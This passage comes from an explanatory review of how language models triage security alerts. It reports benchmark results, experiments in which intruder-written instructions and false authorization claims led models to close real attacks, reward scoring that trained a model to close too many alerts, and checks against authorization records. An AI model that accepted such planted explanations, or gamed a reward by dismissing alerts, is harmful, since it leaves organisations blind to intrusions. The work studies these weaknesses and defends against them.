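| ReAct | 116 (51.6%) | 15 (1.5%) |
| Self-Consistency | 122 (54.2%) | 3 (0.3%) |
| CoVe | 158 (70.2%) | 69 (6.8%) |

The simplest method, Direct-Prompt, missed the fewest attacks and used the fewest tokens, the units of text that determine a model's running cost, but it still missed two attacks in five. In the example SOC, an alert it closed would have about a 1 in 2,500 chance of being an attack. That is above the earlier threshold of 1 in 5,000, so it would still be worth having someone investigate.

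The methods missed many attacks when their searches returned nothing. ReAct closed 98.6% of the attack alerts for which it found no records, but 30.3% of those for which it found at least one. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. Of the 602 attacks missed across the five methods, 211 were closed after searches found no records and 391 after at least one search found something.

A search can come back empty because nothing happened, or because the model used the wrong search term or the wrong hours. The study's own numbers show how little an empty result revealed about which alerts were attacks. Together, the five methods closed 1,148 alerts without having found any records:

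211 attacks ÷ (211 attacks + 937 benign alerts) = 18.4%

Attacks made up 18.0% of the whole sample. The methods closed an alert without finding any records in 18.8% of the attack investigations and 18.3% of the benign ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.02. Closing alerts at random would have worked about as well. When the methods closed an alert after finding at least one record, only 8.9% of the closed alerts were attacks.

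These counts leave out alerts, including some attacks, that a method escalated despite finding nothing. Empty searches were therefore probably slightly more common in attack investigations than in benign ones. If so, an empty result was very weak evidence of an attack and gave the models no reason to judge an alert benign.

An analyst might make the same mistake in the running example by searching for the new task's name, finding nothing else suspicious, and closing the alert. If no other record would mention that name even in an attack, the analyst couldn't have learned anything from the search.

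When the two methods that reviewed their own verdicts changed one, they usually made it worse. Self-Refine corrected 16 verdicts and spoiled 79, while CoVe corrected 25 and spoiled 132. Self-Refine mostly turned closures into escalations, and it had found no new records in 74 of its 95 changes. CoVe made about as many changes in each direction, but it reversed its verdict on 54 of the 121 attacks it had first caught. Reconsidering the same evidence evidently led GPT-4.1 to make new errors.

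The methods also did no more searching before closing an alert than before escalating it. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 successful searches before closing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one. Yet most of the evidence was available, because 199 of the 225 attacks were escalated by at least one method. A SOC that escalated an alert whenever any of the five methods did would have caught 88% of the attacks and escalated 14% of the benign alerts.

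### How AIDA works

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system that divides the investigation among several calls to the model. All the calls use a shared ledger, where they can add entries but can't overwrite existing ones.

1. The Strategist reads the alert and requests searches, up to five in a round.
2. The Executor, which is ordinary software without a language model, runs each search. It records separately whether the search found something, found nothing or failed.
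3. The Strategist commits to a verdict and cites the ledger entries that support it.
4. The Adversary sees the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict and for important evidence that is missing.
5. The Judge weighs the verdict and the challenge. To escalate, it needs concrete evidence of an attack. To close, it needs evidence of a harmless cause or an investigation thorough enough to justify closing. If something important is missing, it can order another round, up to a total of three.

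In one case, a user's mailbox had seven successful logins from one internal address within three minutes. The Strategist called this an attack with 95% confidence because the logins were too close together for a person. The Adversary replied that there were no failed logins or outside addresses, and that a mail program reconnecting would leave the same records. The Judge closed the alert, which was correct. But an intruder using a stolen password from a computer inside the company could also leave these records, and the Judge's reasons for closing the alert would apply equally to that attack.

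With GPT-4.1, AIDA missed seven of the 225 attacks (3.1%) and wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 benign alerts (1.2%). It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, close to the 18.0% that were real attacks. It searched about twice as often before closing an alert as before escalating one, and it always found at least one record before deciding on an attack alert. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

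If these error rates held in the example SOC, AIDA would escalate about 127 alerts a day, including nearly all of the ten attacks. The team could investigate all 127. An alert that AIDA closed would have about a 1 in 32,000 chance of being an attack, so closing it would be the right decision.

It is less clear which part of AIDA accounts for its performance. The researchers removed parts of the system and ran each version on 300 of the alerts, 54 of them attacks. The Strategist alone caught 50 attacks, as many as the full system. Adding the Adversary and the Judge reduced false alarms from five to one but used more than five times as many tokens, and the difference in overall score was not statistically significant. In the main test, the Judge overturned 31 verdicts, all of them wrong escalations of benign alerts, so its reversals did not prevent any attack from being closed.

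The instructions may explain more of the improvement than the debate does. The researchers instructed the Strategist that a missed attack is much worse than an unnecessary escalation, that an empty search doesn't make an alert benign, and that the alert itself may be the only sign of a scanning attack. Nearly all the attacks in this benchmark are scanning. The researchers adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days, and they don't report giving the same advice to the five original methods.

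AIDA also caught 19 of 20 attacks among 337 alerts from a second recording, which had more varied attacks, and raised only two false alarms. It missed one attack because the Strategist searched for a web address that occurred only once in the logs, so the search returned only the original alert. Both the Adversary and the Judge accepted that as enough. Performance also depended heavily on the model. On the 300 alerts, AIDA did as well with the small open model Qwen3.5 9B as with GPT-4.1, but with Llama 3.1 8B it caught only five of the 54 attacks.

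### How little administration the tests contain

The high scores on ALERT-BENCH provide little evidence of how well models detect intruders who work like administrators. Of its 225 attack alerts, 220 come from directory enumeration or WordPress scanning, in which a program tries many web addresses in search of something useful. Three more come from scanning for network services. The remaining two involve sudo, a Linux command that administrators routinely use to run other commands with higher privileges. AIDA caught one of these.

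The rule that triggered an alert nearly determines whether the alert is an attack. Two web-server rules produced all 220 of the web-scanning alerts and none of the benign ones. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed everything else would catch 97.8% of the attacks with no false alarms, which is better than AIDA on both counts. GPT-4.1 could not detect this pattern because it judged each alert separately, but an engineer with access to past verdicts could write such a program in a few minutes.

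The largest group of benign alerts (433) reports successful logins to the mail server. A stolen password can produce the same alert, but no attack in the sample did, so a model that trusted every such login would make no errors on these alerts. The study does include a small test of attacks that look harmless. Three attack alerts had log lines identical to benign ones except for the time and a process number, and AIDA missed all three.

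The other benchmarks also have few cases in which an administrator and an intruder do the same thing.

| Benchmark | Main attacks | Benign activity | Dual-use administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuditBench (Anand and colleagues) | Varied techniques on Linux and Windows | Administration, software installation, browsing, a detector's false alarms | Some, but the staged cases avoid ambiguous activity |
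| SIABENCH triage (Jajodia and colleagues) | Floods, password guessing, botnets, scanning | Media, text and background traffic | Little, if any |
| Workflow study (Eilertsen and colleagues) | One attack on a web server | One half hour on the same server | None described |
| HIDBench (Sun and colleagues) | Intrusions in recorded exercises | Background activity around each attack | Present in the logs at best, with no separate score |
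| ALERT-BENCH (Tsegai and colleagues) | Web scanning | Logins, encrypted connections, antivirus updates | Two attack alerts that involve sudo |

AuditBench comes closest, because its staged benign scenarios include system administration. But the researchers designed the staged scenarios to have clear answers, with attacks that plainly compromised the computer and benign activity that nobody could mistake for an attack. This makes the labels reliable but excludes the cases in which an innocent explanation would be hardest to judge.

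Taken together, the benchmarks don't show that language models generally lean toward either innocent explanations or suspicion. On SecAlertBench and in AuditBench's triage task, models flagged a lot of harmless activity. On ALERT-BENCH, GPT-4.1 closed too many alerts about real attacks with all five methods, and it made comparatively few mistakes on benign alerts.

The task format may explain part of the difference. AuditBench has a model read hundreds of lines of logs, and among so many events something will usually look odd. ALERT-BENCH starts with a single alert, often a minor one such as a failed web request, and the model sees anything more alarming only if its searches find it. The models also differ. HIDBench gave them the same logs, and some were cautious while others were sensitive. Nobody has run the same models on both AuditBench and ALERT-BENCH, so the effects of the task and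 the model can't be separated.

Most of the models in these tests now have successors, including GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5, Llama 4 and even Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newest models in HIDBench. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes. On SIABENCH's longer investigations, GPT-4o answered 58% of the questions in an average scenario, compared with 81% for the later GPT-5. But on AuditBench, larger models often did no better than smaller ones, and GPT-5 raised slightly more false alarms in the triage task than GPT-5 mini. The error rates in this section may therefore be wrong for the models SOCs use now, and correcting them would require running the tests again.

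## Do models believe an intruder's innocent explanation, and does training make it worse?

A model may close an alert on a real attack because the intruder planted an innocent explanation in the text it reads. Other possible causes are the model's prior (its expectation that most alerts are harmless), the wording of its prompt, and the reward it received in training. Canale tests several of these possibilities in the simulated company described earlier. The study is a single-author preprint, and its main triage results come from simulated logs.

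### The simulated company's alerts

Canale added 26 types of attack to the company's logs, along with legitimate activity that resembles them. For example, engineers who respond to an outage may take emergency access, log in to production servers and run commands there, which leaves 20 to 70 events in six logs. Other look-alikes come from routine maintenance, new services, nightly backups, tools that measure a program's performance, and newly installed software.

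Detection software combined suspicious signals into alerts and sent each alert to a language model, along with up to 25 of the events behind it and some context, such as the person's role, usual working hours and on-call status. The model labelled the alert "malicious", "benign" or "needs review" and gave a confidence between 0 and 1. A "benign" label with a confidence of at least 0.7 closed the alert.

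The prompt told the model that "legitimate activity that looks suspicious is common" and listed examples such as on-call engineers and nightly backups. That is true of most companies, but 65 of the 114 alerts in the main test were real attacks. Canale doesn't report a run without this sentence, so it's unclear how many of those alerts the model closed because of it. The prompt also told the model to treat everything in the logs as untrusted data and never as an instruction.

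### Attacks that disappeared from the queue

The detection software raised at least one alert for 39 of the 73 attacks in the main test. Canale counts an attack as lost if the model closed every alert about it, leaving analysts no open alert to investigate.

| Triage | Attack alerts closed | Detected attacks lost (of 39) | False alarms left per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | None | 0 | 32.7 |
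| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small model | 31 of 59 | 17 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 4 | 21 of 59 | 12 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 4 with search tools | 18 of 46 | 9 | 9.3 |

Without search tools, both models removed about 90% of the false alarms, including most of those caused by look-alikes, but lost 31% to 44% of the detected attacks. In this run, 10% of the fields that an intruder could write to contained planted instructions. A separate test, described below, suggests that these made little difference.

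Every event the models cited was in the alert. When the alert was about a real attack, more than half of the events they cited belonged to that attack. So the models often cited events from the attack and still judged them harmless.

Gemini 4 closed 36% of the attack alerts and 90% of the false alarms, so its "benign" verdict had a likelihood ratio of about 0.4. In the earlier example of a SOC where 1 alert in 1,000 is real, that verdict would lower the chance of an attack to about 1 in 2,500. Flash-lite's would lower it only to about 1 in 1,700. Both are above the example's threshold of 1 in 5,000, so the alert would still be worth investigating.

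These losses don't show that the models gave too much weight to details an intruder could fake. The 25 events may not have contained enough evidence, or the prompt may have made the models close alerts too readily. The paired test described earlier is better suited to checking whether faked details misled the models.

### Planted instructions and planted explanations

An intruder can write some of the text that a model reads, such as a program's name or the reason given for emergency access. Canale planted instructions in these fields, for example to classify the activity as benign, and compared each case with an otherwise identical one without them. The instructions rarely worked. Even with instructions in every field the intruder could write, flash-lite closed only one attack because of them, and it kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none because of them.

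Plausible claims that the activity was authorized or routine worked more often.

| Result | Flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks closed without any planted claim | 19 of 46 | 4 of 28 |
| Remaining attacks closed with one claim | 22% of 27 | 17% of 24 |
| Remaining attacks closed within four tries | 37% | 17% |
| Remaining attacks closed within eight tries | 56% | Not tested |

With a single claim, the two models did about equally badly. Further tries led flash-lite to close more attacks, but Gemini 4 closed no more. Gemini 4's 17% is only four attacks, and some of those may be chance, because about 10% of verdicts in the test of planted instructions changed for unrelated reasons. Both models called the activity malicious in more than 80% of the attempts.

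A model told to treat log fields as data can follow that instruction exactly and still accept a false claim of authorization, because the claim isn't an instruction. To reject the claim on good grounds, the model needs to check it against evidence the intruder couldn't have written.

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) come closer to a paired test in *ALIBI*, a study of malware files. They had three models judge malicious programs before and after adding text that presented each one as legitimate security software. The added text didn't change what the programs did, and the models could still see the suspicious features.

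Gemini 2.5 Pro called 35 of the 50 original Windows programs malicious. After the researchers added the false story, it called 30 of those 35 benign. Explicit instructions in the same place changed none of the 35 verdicts to benign. As in Canale's experiment, giving the model a reason for an answer worked where telling it what to answer did not.

The two newer models, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, called none of the 35 programs benign, but GPT-5.5 Pro gave 25 of them a verdict milder than "malicious", and Claude did so for 15. These numbers overstate the story's effect because the researchers chose the programs by Gemini's original verdicts, and GPT-5.5 Pro had already called at least nine of its 25 "suspicious" before the story was added.

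The story also had more effect when it explained the evidence better. Gemini 2.5 Pro called 40% of the 35 programs benign when given a general claim that their purpose was harmless, and 83% when the story accounted for their suspicious features. The story fitted the behavior of 40 Linux programs less well, and Gemini 2.5 Pro called 16 of them benign.

These results are strong evidence that a model can give far too much weight to an explanation that an intruder can write with almost no effort. But the models judged files rather than alerts, and the planted text was much longer than the name of a scheduled task. A name alone might have a smaller effect.

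### How much the prompt changes

Choi and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt, in which they warned Gemini 2.5 Pro that an attacker might control the text in a file and told it to check any claim in a file about the file itself. In a direct comparison, the model called 15 of 35 malicious programs (43%) benign, down from 29. The researchers tested the prompt only on malicious programs, so the result doesn't show how many legitimate ones the model would have flagged with it.

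A prompt that helps a model catch more attacks can also make it flag many more harmless texts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested several prompts on Llama 3.1 8B in a related task, recognizing texts with instructions planted to mislead a model. With a plain prompt, the model caught 11% of them and flagged 1.4% of harmless texts. With a prompt that cast it as a security analyst, it caught 93% but flagged 18.9% of the harmless texts, including 91% of the ordinary emails in one collection.

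A prompt can thus make a model much more suspicious or trusting without making it much better at telling the two kinds of text apart. Anand and colleagues found that the effect also varies between models. Some instructions may also improve judgment, such as the stricter standard for closing alerts that Tsegai and colleagues gave AIDA.

### Limiting what the model may close

Another approach is to let the model make fewer decisions. Canale added fixed rules, which the study calls a policy, to a system with better detection software:

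1. Rare, severe signals go straight to an analyst.
2. An alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more also goes to an analyst, without a call to the model.
3. The model can close any other alert, but only if it answers "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.9.

In three simulated two-day periods, the detection software found 127 of 209 attacks. The policy sent 102 of the 127 to analysts whatever the model answered, so only 25 depended on its verdict. Gemini 4 lost none of the 25 and reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. Canale then generated three new periods without changing the system, and Gemini 4 lost four attacks, so the earlier score of zero was partly luck.

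The model hadn't become better at recognizing attacks. It closed 109 of the 395 attack alerts and 61 of the 87 false alarms, so the likelihood ratio of its "benign" verdict was again about 0.4. In the first three periods, these mistakes didn't completely hide any attack, because at least one other alert about each attack remained open. The detection software produced many alerts per attack because it passed part of each risk score on to related accounts, computers and services.

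This redundancy also helped against planted claims. Canale tested such claims in seven of the attacks that depended on the model, and all seven attacks remained visible. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two cases, but each attack had another alert that the intruder couldn't influence.

An intrusion that looks like routine administration may produce only one alert, and its risk score may be modest. In the running example, the new task and the unusual hour gave a score of 0.75 under the weights assumed earlier. The policy would leave that alert to the model, and if the model closed it, there might be no other alert.

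The policy also doesn't help with attacks that raise no alert. The detection software found 113 of 128 attacks of the types its rules were adjusted for, but only 14 of 81 attacks of other types.

### Training on past alerts

Canale also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on alerts from ten other simulated periods. Before training, the model labeled almost everything benign and closed 84% of the attack alerts in a test.

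Training had two stages. In supervised tuning, the model learned from examples with the correct verdict and the relevant events. In reinforcement learning, it wrote eight answers to each alert, a program scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. Canale left ten attack types out of the training data to test the model on unfamiliar attacks. Four of those types produced the 83 "unseen" attack alerts in the table.

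| Training | Familiar attack alerts closed (of 170) | Unseen attack alerts closed (of 83) | False alarms closed (of 159) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one pass through the data | 11% | 36% | 89% |
| Supervised, two passes | 2% | 13% | 89% |
| One supervised pass, then reinforcement learning (six runs) | 14–34% | 43–86% | 94–99% |

All six runs of reinforcement learning made the model close more alerts of every kind, including a few more false alarms and many more attacks. On unseen attack types, the likelihood ratio of a "benign" verdict rose from 0.40 after one supervised pass to between 0.45 and 0.87 after reinforcement learning, so the verdict became weaker evidence that an alert was harmless. A second supervised pass instead lowered the ratio to 0.15.

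The training didn't make the model invent events either. In a related test with all attack types in the training data, 99% of the events the model cited in attack alerts belonged to the attack. It still closed 16 to 27% of those alerts, so a model can evidently cite the right events and still misinterpret them.

Reinforcement learning helped in that test. The model closed 27% of the attack alerts after supervised tuning and 16% after reinforcement learning, although Canale did only one such run. The harmful effect may therefore depend on which attacks the training data contains and how cautious the model was beforehand.

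### Why the reward might favor closing alerts

Canale suggests that the scoring trained the model to close too many alerts. Each answer earned the following points, with smaller adjustments for the events it cited.

| Answer | If the alert is an attack | If it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Benign (closes the alert) | −1 | +1 |
| Needs review | +0.5 | 0 |
| Malicious | +1 | −0.5 |

Suppose the chance of an attack is *p*. Answering "benign" earns (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−1) = 1 − 2*p* points on average, and asking for a review earns 0.5*p*. Closing therefore pays better when

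1 − 2*p* > 0.5*p*, so when *p* < 0.4.

Answering "malicious" earns 1.5*p* − 0.5 on average, which is less than closing the alert earns whenever *p* is below 0.4. So a model that learned to maximize its score would close an alert even if it thought there was a 39% chance of an attack.

Under these scores, a missed attack is only 1.5 times as bad as an unnecessary review. Closing an alert for a real attack earns 1.5 points less than sending it for review, and sending a harmless alert for review earns 1 point less than closing it. In the earlier cost example, a missed intrusion cost 5,000 times as much as an investigation.

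The model's *p* is probably below 0.4 more often for unfamiliar attacks than for familiar ones. That would explain why the model closed so many unseen attacks, but it is a hypothesis. Canale couldn't measure the model's own estimate of *p*, because every supervised example gave a confidence of 0.9 and the trained model then gave 0.9 for every answer.

Canale tested the hypothesis by raising the penalty for closing an attack from 1 point to 5, which lowers the break-even chance to about 15%. The share of unseen attack alerts closed fell from 57% to 43% in one pair of runs and rose from 68% to 70% in the other.

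The mixed result doesn't rule out the hypothesis, because the training method weakens the effect of the larger penalty. The method compares the eight answers to an alert with one another and rescales the differences. If seven answers ask for a review and one closes the alert on a real attack, the closing answer gets the same rescaled score under either penalty. The larger penalty matters only when the eight answers earn at least three different scores.

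The amount of training was also small. Of the 320 groups of answers the model could learn from, at most 39 had scores that differed enough to change it. Reinforcement learning increased closures in all six runs in this setup, so that finding is more reliable than the explanation for it.

### CrowdStrike's classifier

A much larger study, *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026), found that reinforcement learning improved triage. The CrowdStrike researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 388,336 real Windows detections from eight weeks and tested it on 42,686 from a later week. People at a large SOC had labeled the detections.

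They first improved the prompt automatically. They then had the model write out its reasoning and trained it on the reasoning that led to correct labels. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct label in the right format and 0 otherwise. A second model estimated whether each verdict was correct, so that a SOC could close or prioritize only the detections with high-confidence verdicts.

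| Stage | Overall accuracy | Benign detections closed with high confidence | Closed detections that were benign | Malicious detections prioritized with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved prompt only | 66.1% | 39.2% | 88.7% | 42.4% |
| After practice on its own reasoning | 76.0% | 52.2% | 90.8% | 44.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 82.6% | 64.8% | 90.8% | 53.0% |

In the last step, the system closed more benign detections with no drop in the share of closures that were correct, and it also prioritized more malicious detections. A model that had only become more likely to answer "benign" would probably not have improved on both.

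This is evidence against blaming reinforcement learning in general, or even the break-even point in Canale's reward. CrowdStrike's model got 1 point for a correct label and couldn't ask for a review, so it earned more by answering "benign" whenever the chance of an attack was below 0.5. That threshold favors closing even more than Canale's 0.4 does. But CrowdStrike trained its model for 8,000 steps of 48 detections each, compared with Canale's 320 groups in total. CrowdStrike's test also didn't deliberately leave out whole types of attack.

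The system made more mistakes on new data. The researchers set the threshold for closing detections so that 98% of those closed would be benign, and it met that target on the data they used to choose it. In the later test week, only 90.8% of closed detections were benign. Of the detections the system labeled malicious, about 99% still were, so the change in the data mainly caused it to close more attacks.

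The published scores imply that about 39% of a 1,000-detection sample from the test week was benign. If the whole week had the same mix, the system would have closed roughly 2,500 harmless detections and 260 malicious ones out of every 10,000. An older kind of classifier, which gives a label without reasoning first, would have closed about 850 harmless ones and 15 malicious ones.

With a looser threshold, that simpler classifier closed 75.6% of the benign detections in the test week, and 89.2% of its closures were correct. Much of the reasoning system's apparent advantage in closing benign detections therefore came from accepting more errors. Its advantage on malicious detections was more reliable, since it prioritized 53.0% of them and the classifier prioritized 34.7%, and it made slightly fewer errors.

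Without extra safeguards, the automatic work on the prompt also produced shortcuts, such as calling a detection benign if the file was common enough. These rules reached 87.5% accuracy on the development data, close to the fully trained model's 87.7%, but Khanna and colleagues rejected them as brittle. Such a rule would also call PsExec benign at any company whose administrators use it, no matter who started it.

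The study's system was trained and tested on analysts' verdicts, and analysts may label an attack benign if its cover story fools them. This limits what the study can show about disguised intrusions, as it would for any system trained and tested this way.

### Does mostly benign training data make models too trusting?

These studies don't answer this question, because neither is known to have trained on mostly benign alerts. In Canale's full training set, 57% of the alerts were about attacks. Khanna and colleagues don't give the mix of their training data, but the mix in their test sample suggests that most of the training alerts may have been about attacks too. Testing the effect properly would require training the same model several times on the same kinds of alerts, changing only the share that are benign.

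Models not trained for triage can also lean toward "benign". On the sample of 1,000 CrowdStrike detections, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized 97% of the benign detections but only 47% of the malicious ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognized 91% of the benign detections and 31% of the malicious ones. The untrained version of CrowdStrike's model was more balanced, at 64% and 67%, although its overall accuracy was about the same as Opus's.

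Opus's answers would make more sense in an ordinary queue, where almost every alert is harmless, than in a sample where about 61% of the detections were malicious. The model may have already expected most alerts to be harmless, or it may have reacted to the prompt or to details of the detections. The detections included one kind of base rate, the percentage of past detections that were real threats, but the researchers didn't test whether changing or removing that number affected the verdicts.

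Canale's experiment suggests how benign examples could mislead a model even when the training data as a whole is balanced. Of the 83 unseen attack alerts, 56 concerned emergency access taken without an incident to justify it. Canale had left this type of attack out of the training data, so the model had probably seen emergency access mainly in legitimate responses to outages. It closed 25 of the 56 alerts after one supervised pass and between 41 and 55 after reinforcement learning.

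The missing examples can't be the whole explanation, because a second supervised pass over the same data reduced the number to 10. Still, a SOC that trains a model on its own tickets may have the same gap. If no known intruder there has ever used PsExec, every example of PsExec in the training data will be labeled "benign".

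## Can authorization records replace judgments of plausibility?

An analyst who asks whether the task in the running example could be backup maintenance will conclude that it could, even if an intruder created it. An intruder picks the name, the tool and perhaps the hour to make the task look like maintenance. It is harder for an intruder to prepare for the question "which approved change was this?", because the analyst has to answer it from an authorization record. Such a record shows that a named person had permission for a given action at a given time, and it is kept where that person cannot alter it.

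When analysts judge plausibility, they need some reason to think the activity is malicious before they escalate it. If they look for an approved change instead, the lack of one is enough reason to escalate.

### Comparing the log with the records

The check has five steps:

1. Extract the facts from the logs: which account acted, from which computer, on which machine, at what time, and what it did. For a scheduled task, this includes the program that the task starts.
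2. Search the ticket system for changes to that machine at that time. Look up the on-call schedule, the device inventory and any temporary grant of privileges as well.
3. Compare each field separately.
4. Treat a partial match as no match.
5. If every field matches, close the alert and write down the ticket number. Otherwise, escalate the alert or ask the named person over a separate channel.

Suppose the account in the running example belongs to an administrator called Dana, the server is FS-02, and the analyst finds a ticket for that evening.

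| Field | In the log | In the ticket | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Dana's account | Dana | Yes |
| Which machine | FS-02 | FS-01 and FS-02 | Yes |
| When | Tuesday, 22:10 | Tuesday, 21:00 to 23:00 | Yes |
| What | A new task that starts a program in C:\ProgramData | A backup update, with a task that starts a program in the vendor's folder | No |

An analyst judging plausibility would probably close this alert, since the ticket explains the server, the hour and the task's name. But an intruder who had read Dana's email could have learned about the planned update and used it as a cover story. Or the vendor may have moved its updater to a new folder. The ticket doesn't show which of these happened, so the alert stays open.

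The other records establish narrower facts. The device inventory can show whether the PsExec connection came from Dana's own computer. If it came from a laptop at the reception desk, Dana's ticket doesn't explain it. The on-call schedule shows who was responsible for urgent problems that night, but being on call isn't permission to create a particular task. A temporary grant shows whether Dana had administrator rights on FS-02 at 22:10, but not what she was supposed to do with them.

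Ordinary software can compare names, machines and times without a language model. The "what" field is harder to compare because people describe planned work in sentences. A language model could turn those sentences into fields for the software to compare, but if it also decides whether the ticket matches the activity closely enough, it is judging plausibility again.

### A ticket number is only a claim

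An intruder could write "approved under CHG-4821" in the new task's description, but this is evidence of approval only if the ticket system confirms it. In Canale's simulated company, the planted explanations that worked on the models included a ticket number in a justification field, and the models had no ticket system to check it against.

The analyst has to check that the ticket exists, that it covers this action, and that someone with the authority to approve the change did so before the action. Confirming only that the ticket exists isn't enough, because an intruder can copy a real number from somebody's mailbox. Searching by server and time is safer than searching by the number in the log, because an intruder who wrote that number could choose which ticket the analyst reads.

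In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues describe how Google checks such references with software. Staff attach a "structured justification", such as a bug, ticket or customer case number, to an action in the audit log. If a support employee looks at a customer's payment details, software can check that the details belong to the customer who opened the case. This would be much harder to automate if staff wrote their justifications as free text.

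A company can also require the justification before it allows the action. Barrett and colleagues suggest introducing this gradually for customer support. At first, only employees with an open ticket get access to customer records. Later, a ticket gives access only to the data of the customer it concerns, for a limited time and with the customer's approval. The chapter doesn't report how many improper accesses these checks have caught or prevented.

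### Asking the person who apparently did it

When no record matches, asking the account's owner may be the quickest way to get more evidence. Slack's *Distributed Security Alerting* describes how the company automated this. The idea is fairly old, since Rapid7 (2017) already quoted Slack's steps.

After an employee runs a sensitive command, a bot sends them a Slack message naming the command and the server. When the employee acknowledges it, the bot sends a confirmation request to their phone. An intruder who has taken over the employee's Slack account can acknowledge the message but can't confirm the command without the phone. If the employee denies the action or doesn't respond within a few minutes, the alert goes to the security team, so deleting the bot's message doesn't help the intruder. Some actions go to the security team whatever the employee answers.

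Dropbox built a similar bot and published its code. The bot also asks for a short explanation, which the security team sees when it reviews the day's alerts. If the employee denies the action, the bot alerts the team immediately. To avoid annoying people, the bot stops asking about most types of alert for a while after an employee has answered. Dropbox reasons that three uses of the administrative command sudo in a row, in the same context, all come from the same person. That is usually right, but an intruder who takes over the employee's session just after a genuine confirmation could act without triggering another question.

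In the running example, the bot would ask Dana whether she created the task on FS-02 at 22:10. If she says no, the security team can disable her account within minutes. If she is asleep, the alert goes to the team, as it would without the bot. If an analyst phones her instead, the analyst should get the number from the staff directory, because an intruder could have put a false one in the ticket or in Dana's email signature.

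A confirmation shows that Dana probably performed the action, not that anybody approved it. In the Salesforce thefts, employees connected the intruders' app themselves, so they would have truthfully confirmed it if a bot had asked. A busy employee might also approve an unexpected request on their phone out of habit. Slack and Dropbox show that the method is practical, but neither reports how often employees have confirmed an intruder's action by mistake, so their accounts don't show how reliable it is.

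Even so, asking could save a SOC a lot of work. In the earlier example with 10,000 alerts a day, about 1,000 harmless alerts and nine or ten attacks had no matching change record, and the team could investigate only 160 alerts. Suppose a bot asks employees about all of them, and they confirm 90% of the harmless actions and none of the attacks. That would leave about 110 alerts, including nearly all the attacks, and the team could investigate every one.

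This calculation assumes that someone can be asked about each alert. A service account has no user to ask, and the administrator responsible for it may not know why it did something at three in the morning. A thousand questions a day would also be a lot for a small IT department, and people who get too many questions are more likely to confirm without reading.

### Triage agents connected to company records

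Several companies have recently connected AI agents to internal sources that could help with this check. InfoQ (2026) describes the triage agent at Figma, the design software company. The agent reads the Slack discussion about an alert and can search audit logs from cloud, login and code-hosting services, along with more than 100 other sources. Figma reports that the system cut the time to resolve complex alerts by about 70% and urgent calls to on-call staff by 20%. It reduced the calls by lowering the severity of some alerts, which is an improvement only if those alerts were harmless.

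An audit log shows what an account did but not whether anyone had approved it. A Slack message that reads "that was me, planned work" is a claim by whoever controls the account that posted it. An agent can therefore read more than 100 sources and still have no authorization record.

Elastic reports that its own security team raised the share of correct AI verdicts from 60% to 92% without changing the model. The team gave its agents more context:

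- the instructions for investigating each type of alert
- data about users from Workday, a personnel system
- the reasons analysts had given for closing alerts from the same rule in the past 30 days.

The improvement suggests that missing context caused many of the earlier errors. But these are the company's own figures, and when nearly all alerts are harmless, a high share of verdicts can be correct even if many attacks are missed.

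Past closure reasons are also a poor substitute for approvals. If an analyst closed last week's PsExec alert as backup maintenance, the agent learns only that someone accepted that explanation then, not whether anyone approved tonight's task. An intruder who imitates routine work will often produce activity like that in alerts analysts have already closed, so giving the agent past closure reasons could make a cover story more convincing.

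Databricks, a data software company, runs fixed filters before any of its 17 specialized triage agents, according to *Scaling Security Alert Triage With Specialized Agents on Databricks*, by Shapton, Hanify and Pezzino. Filters like these save model calls, but their safety depends on what they match. A filter that closed alerts because the account belonged to an administrator would close the running example even if someone had stolen Dana's password, while a filter that required a matching ticket would leave it open.

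### What context was worth in a controlled test

None of these companies' figures isolates the effect of a particular record, but Canale tested this in the simulated company by removing information from the systems one piece at a time.

| What was missing | System | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role, team, usual hours, on-call status and device inventory | Triage by a small model, flash-lite | 30% of attacks kept | 21% kept, with equal false alarms |
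| Device inventory | Detection software that combines signals | 31 false alarms a day | 51 (64% more) |
| Registry of approved software builds | Detection software that combines signals | 31 false alarms a day | 31 (no change) |

The small model's test included 73 attacks, so the fall from 30% to 21% means that about 15 attacks remained visible to analysts instead of 22. Without the context, the model closed more alerts about attacks but left the same number of false alarms. A plausible reason is that the context can contradict an innocent explanation as well as support one. If the model isn't told that a person works days and isn't on call, it has less reason to treat activity on their account at night as suspicious.

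Without the device inventory, the detection software couldn't link a computer to its owner. It split the evidence between the two and could raise an alert for each about the same harmless activity, but the share of attacks detected hardly changed. The build registry made no measurable difference because other logs already showed when someone ran an unapproved build, so a record adds little if the same fact is available elsewhere.

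These results show that context about people and devices helps, but they don't measure the record check, because the model never compared an alert with an approved change. Most of the information was background for judging what was normal. The result for the small model also comes from one simulated two-day period. Measuring the check would require alerts with realistic tickets, including tickets that match an attack in every field but one.

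### Emergencies, old inventories and vague tickets

Administrators sometimes have to act before they can file a ticket. When a server fails at night, waiting for approval could do more damage than repairing it without approval. A strict record check would flag all this emergency work, but an analyst who knows that emergencies often lack tickets might start excusing every missing ticket.

A better approach is to create a different record for emergencies. Google uses "breakglass" access, which lets authorized staff bypass the normal permission system. Barrett and colleagues recommend monitoring every use and limiting access to the team that keeps the service running. A team might then review its uses at a weekly meeting, since colleagues know the work well enough to notice if someone keeps using emergency access on a system they have no need to touch.

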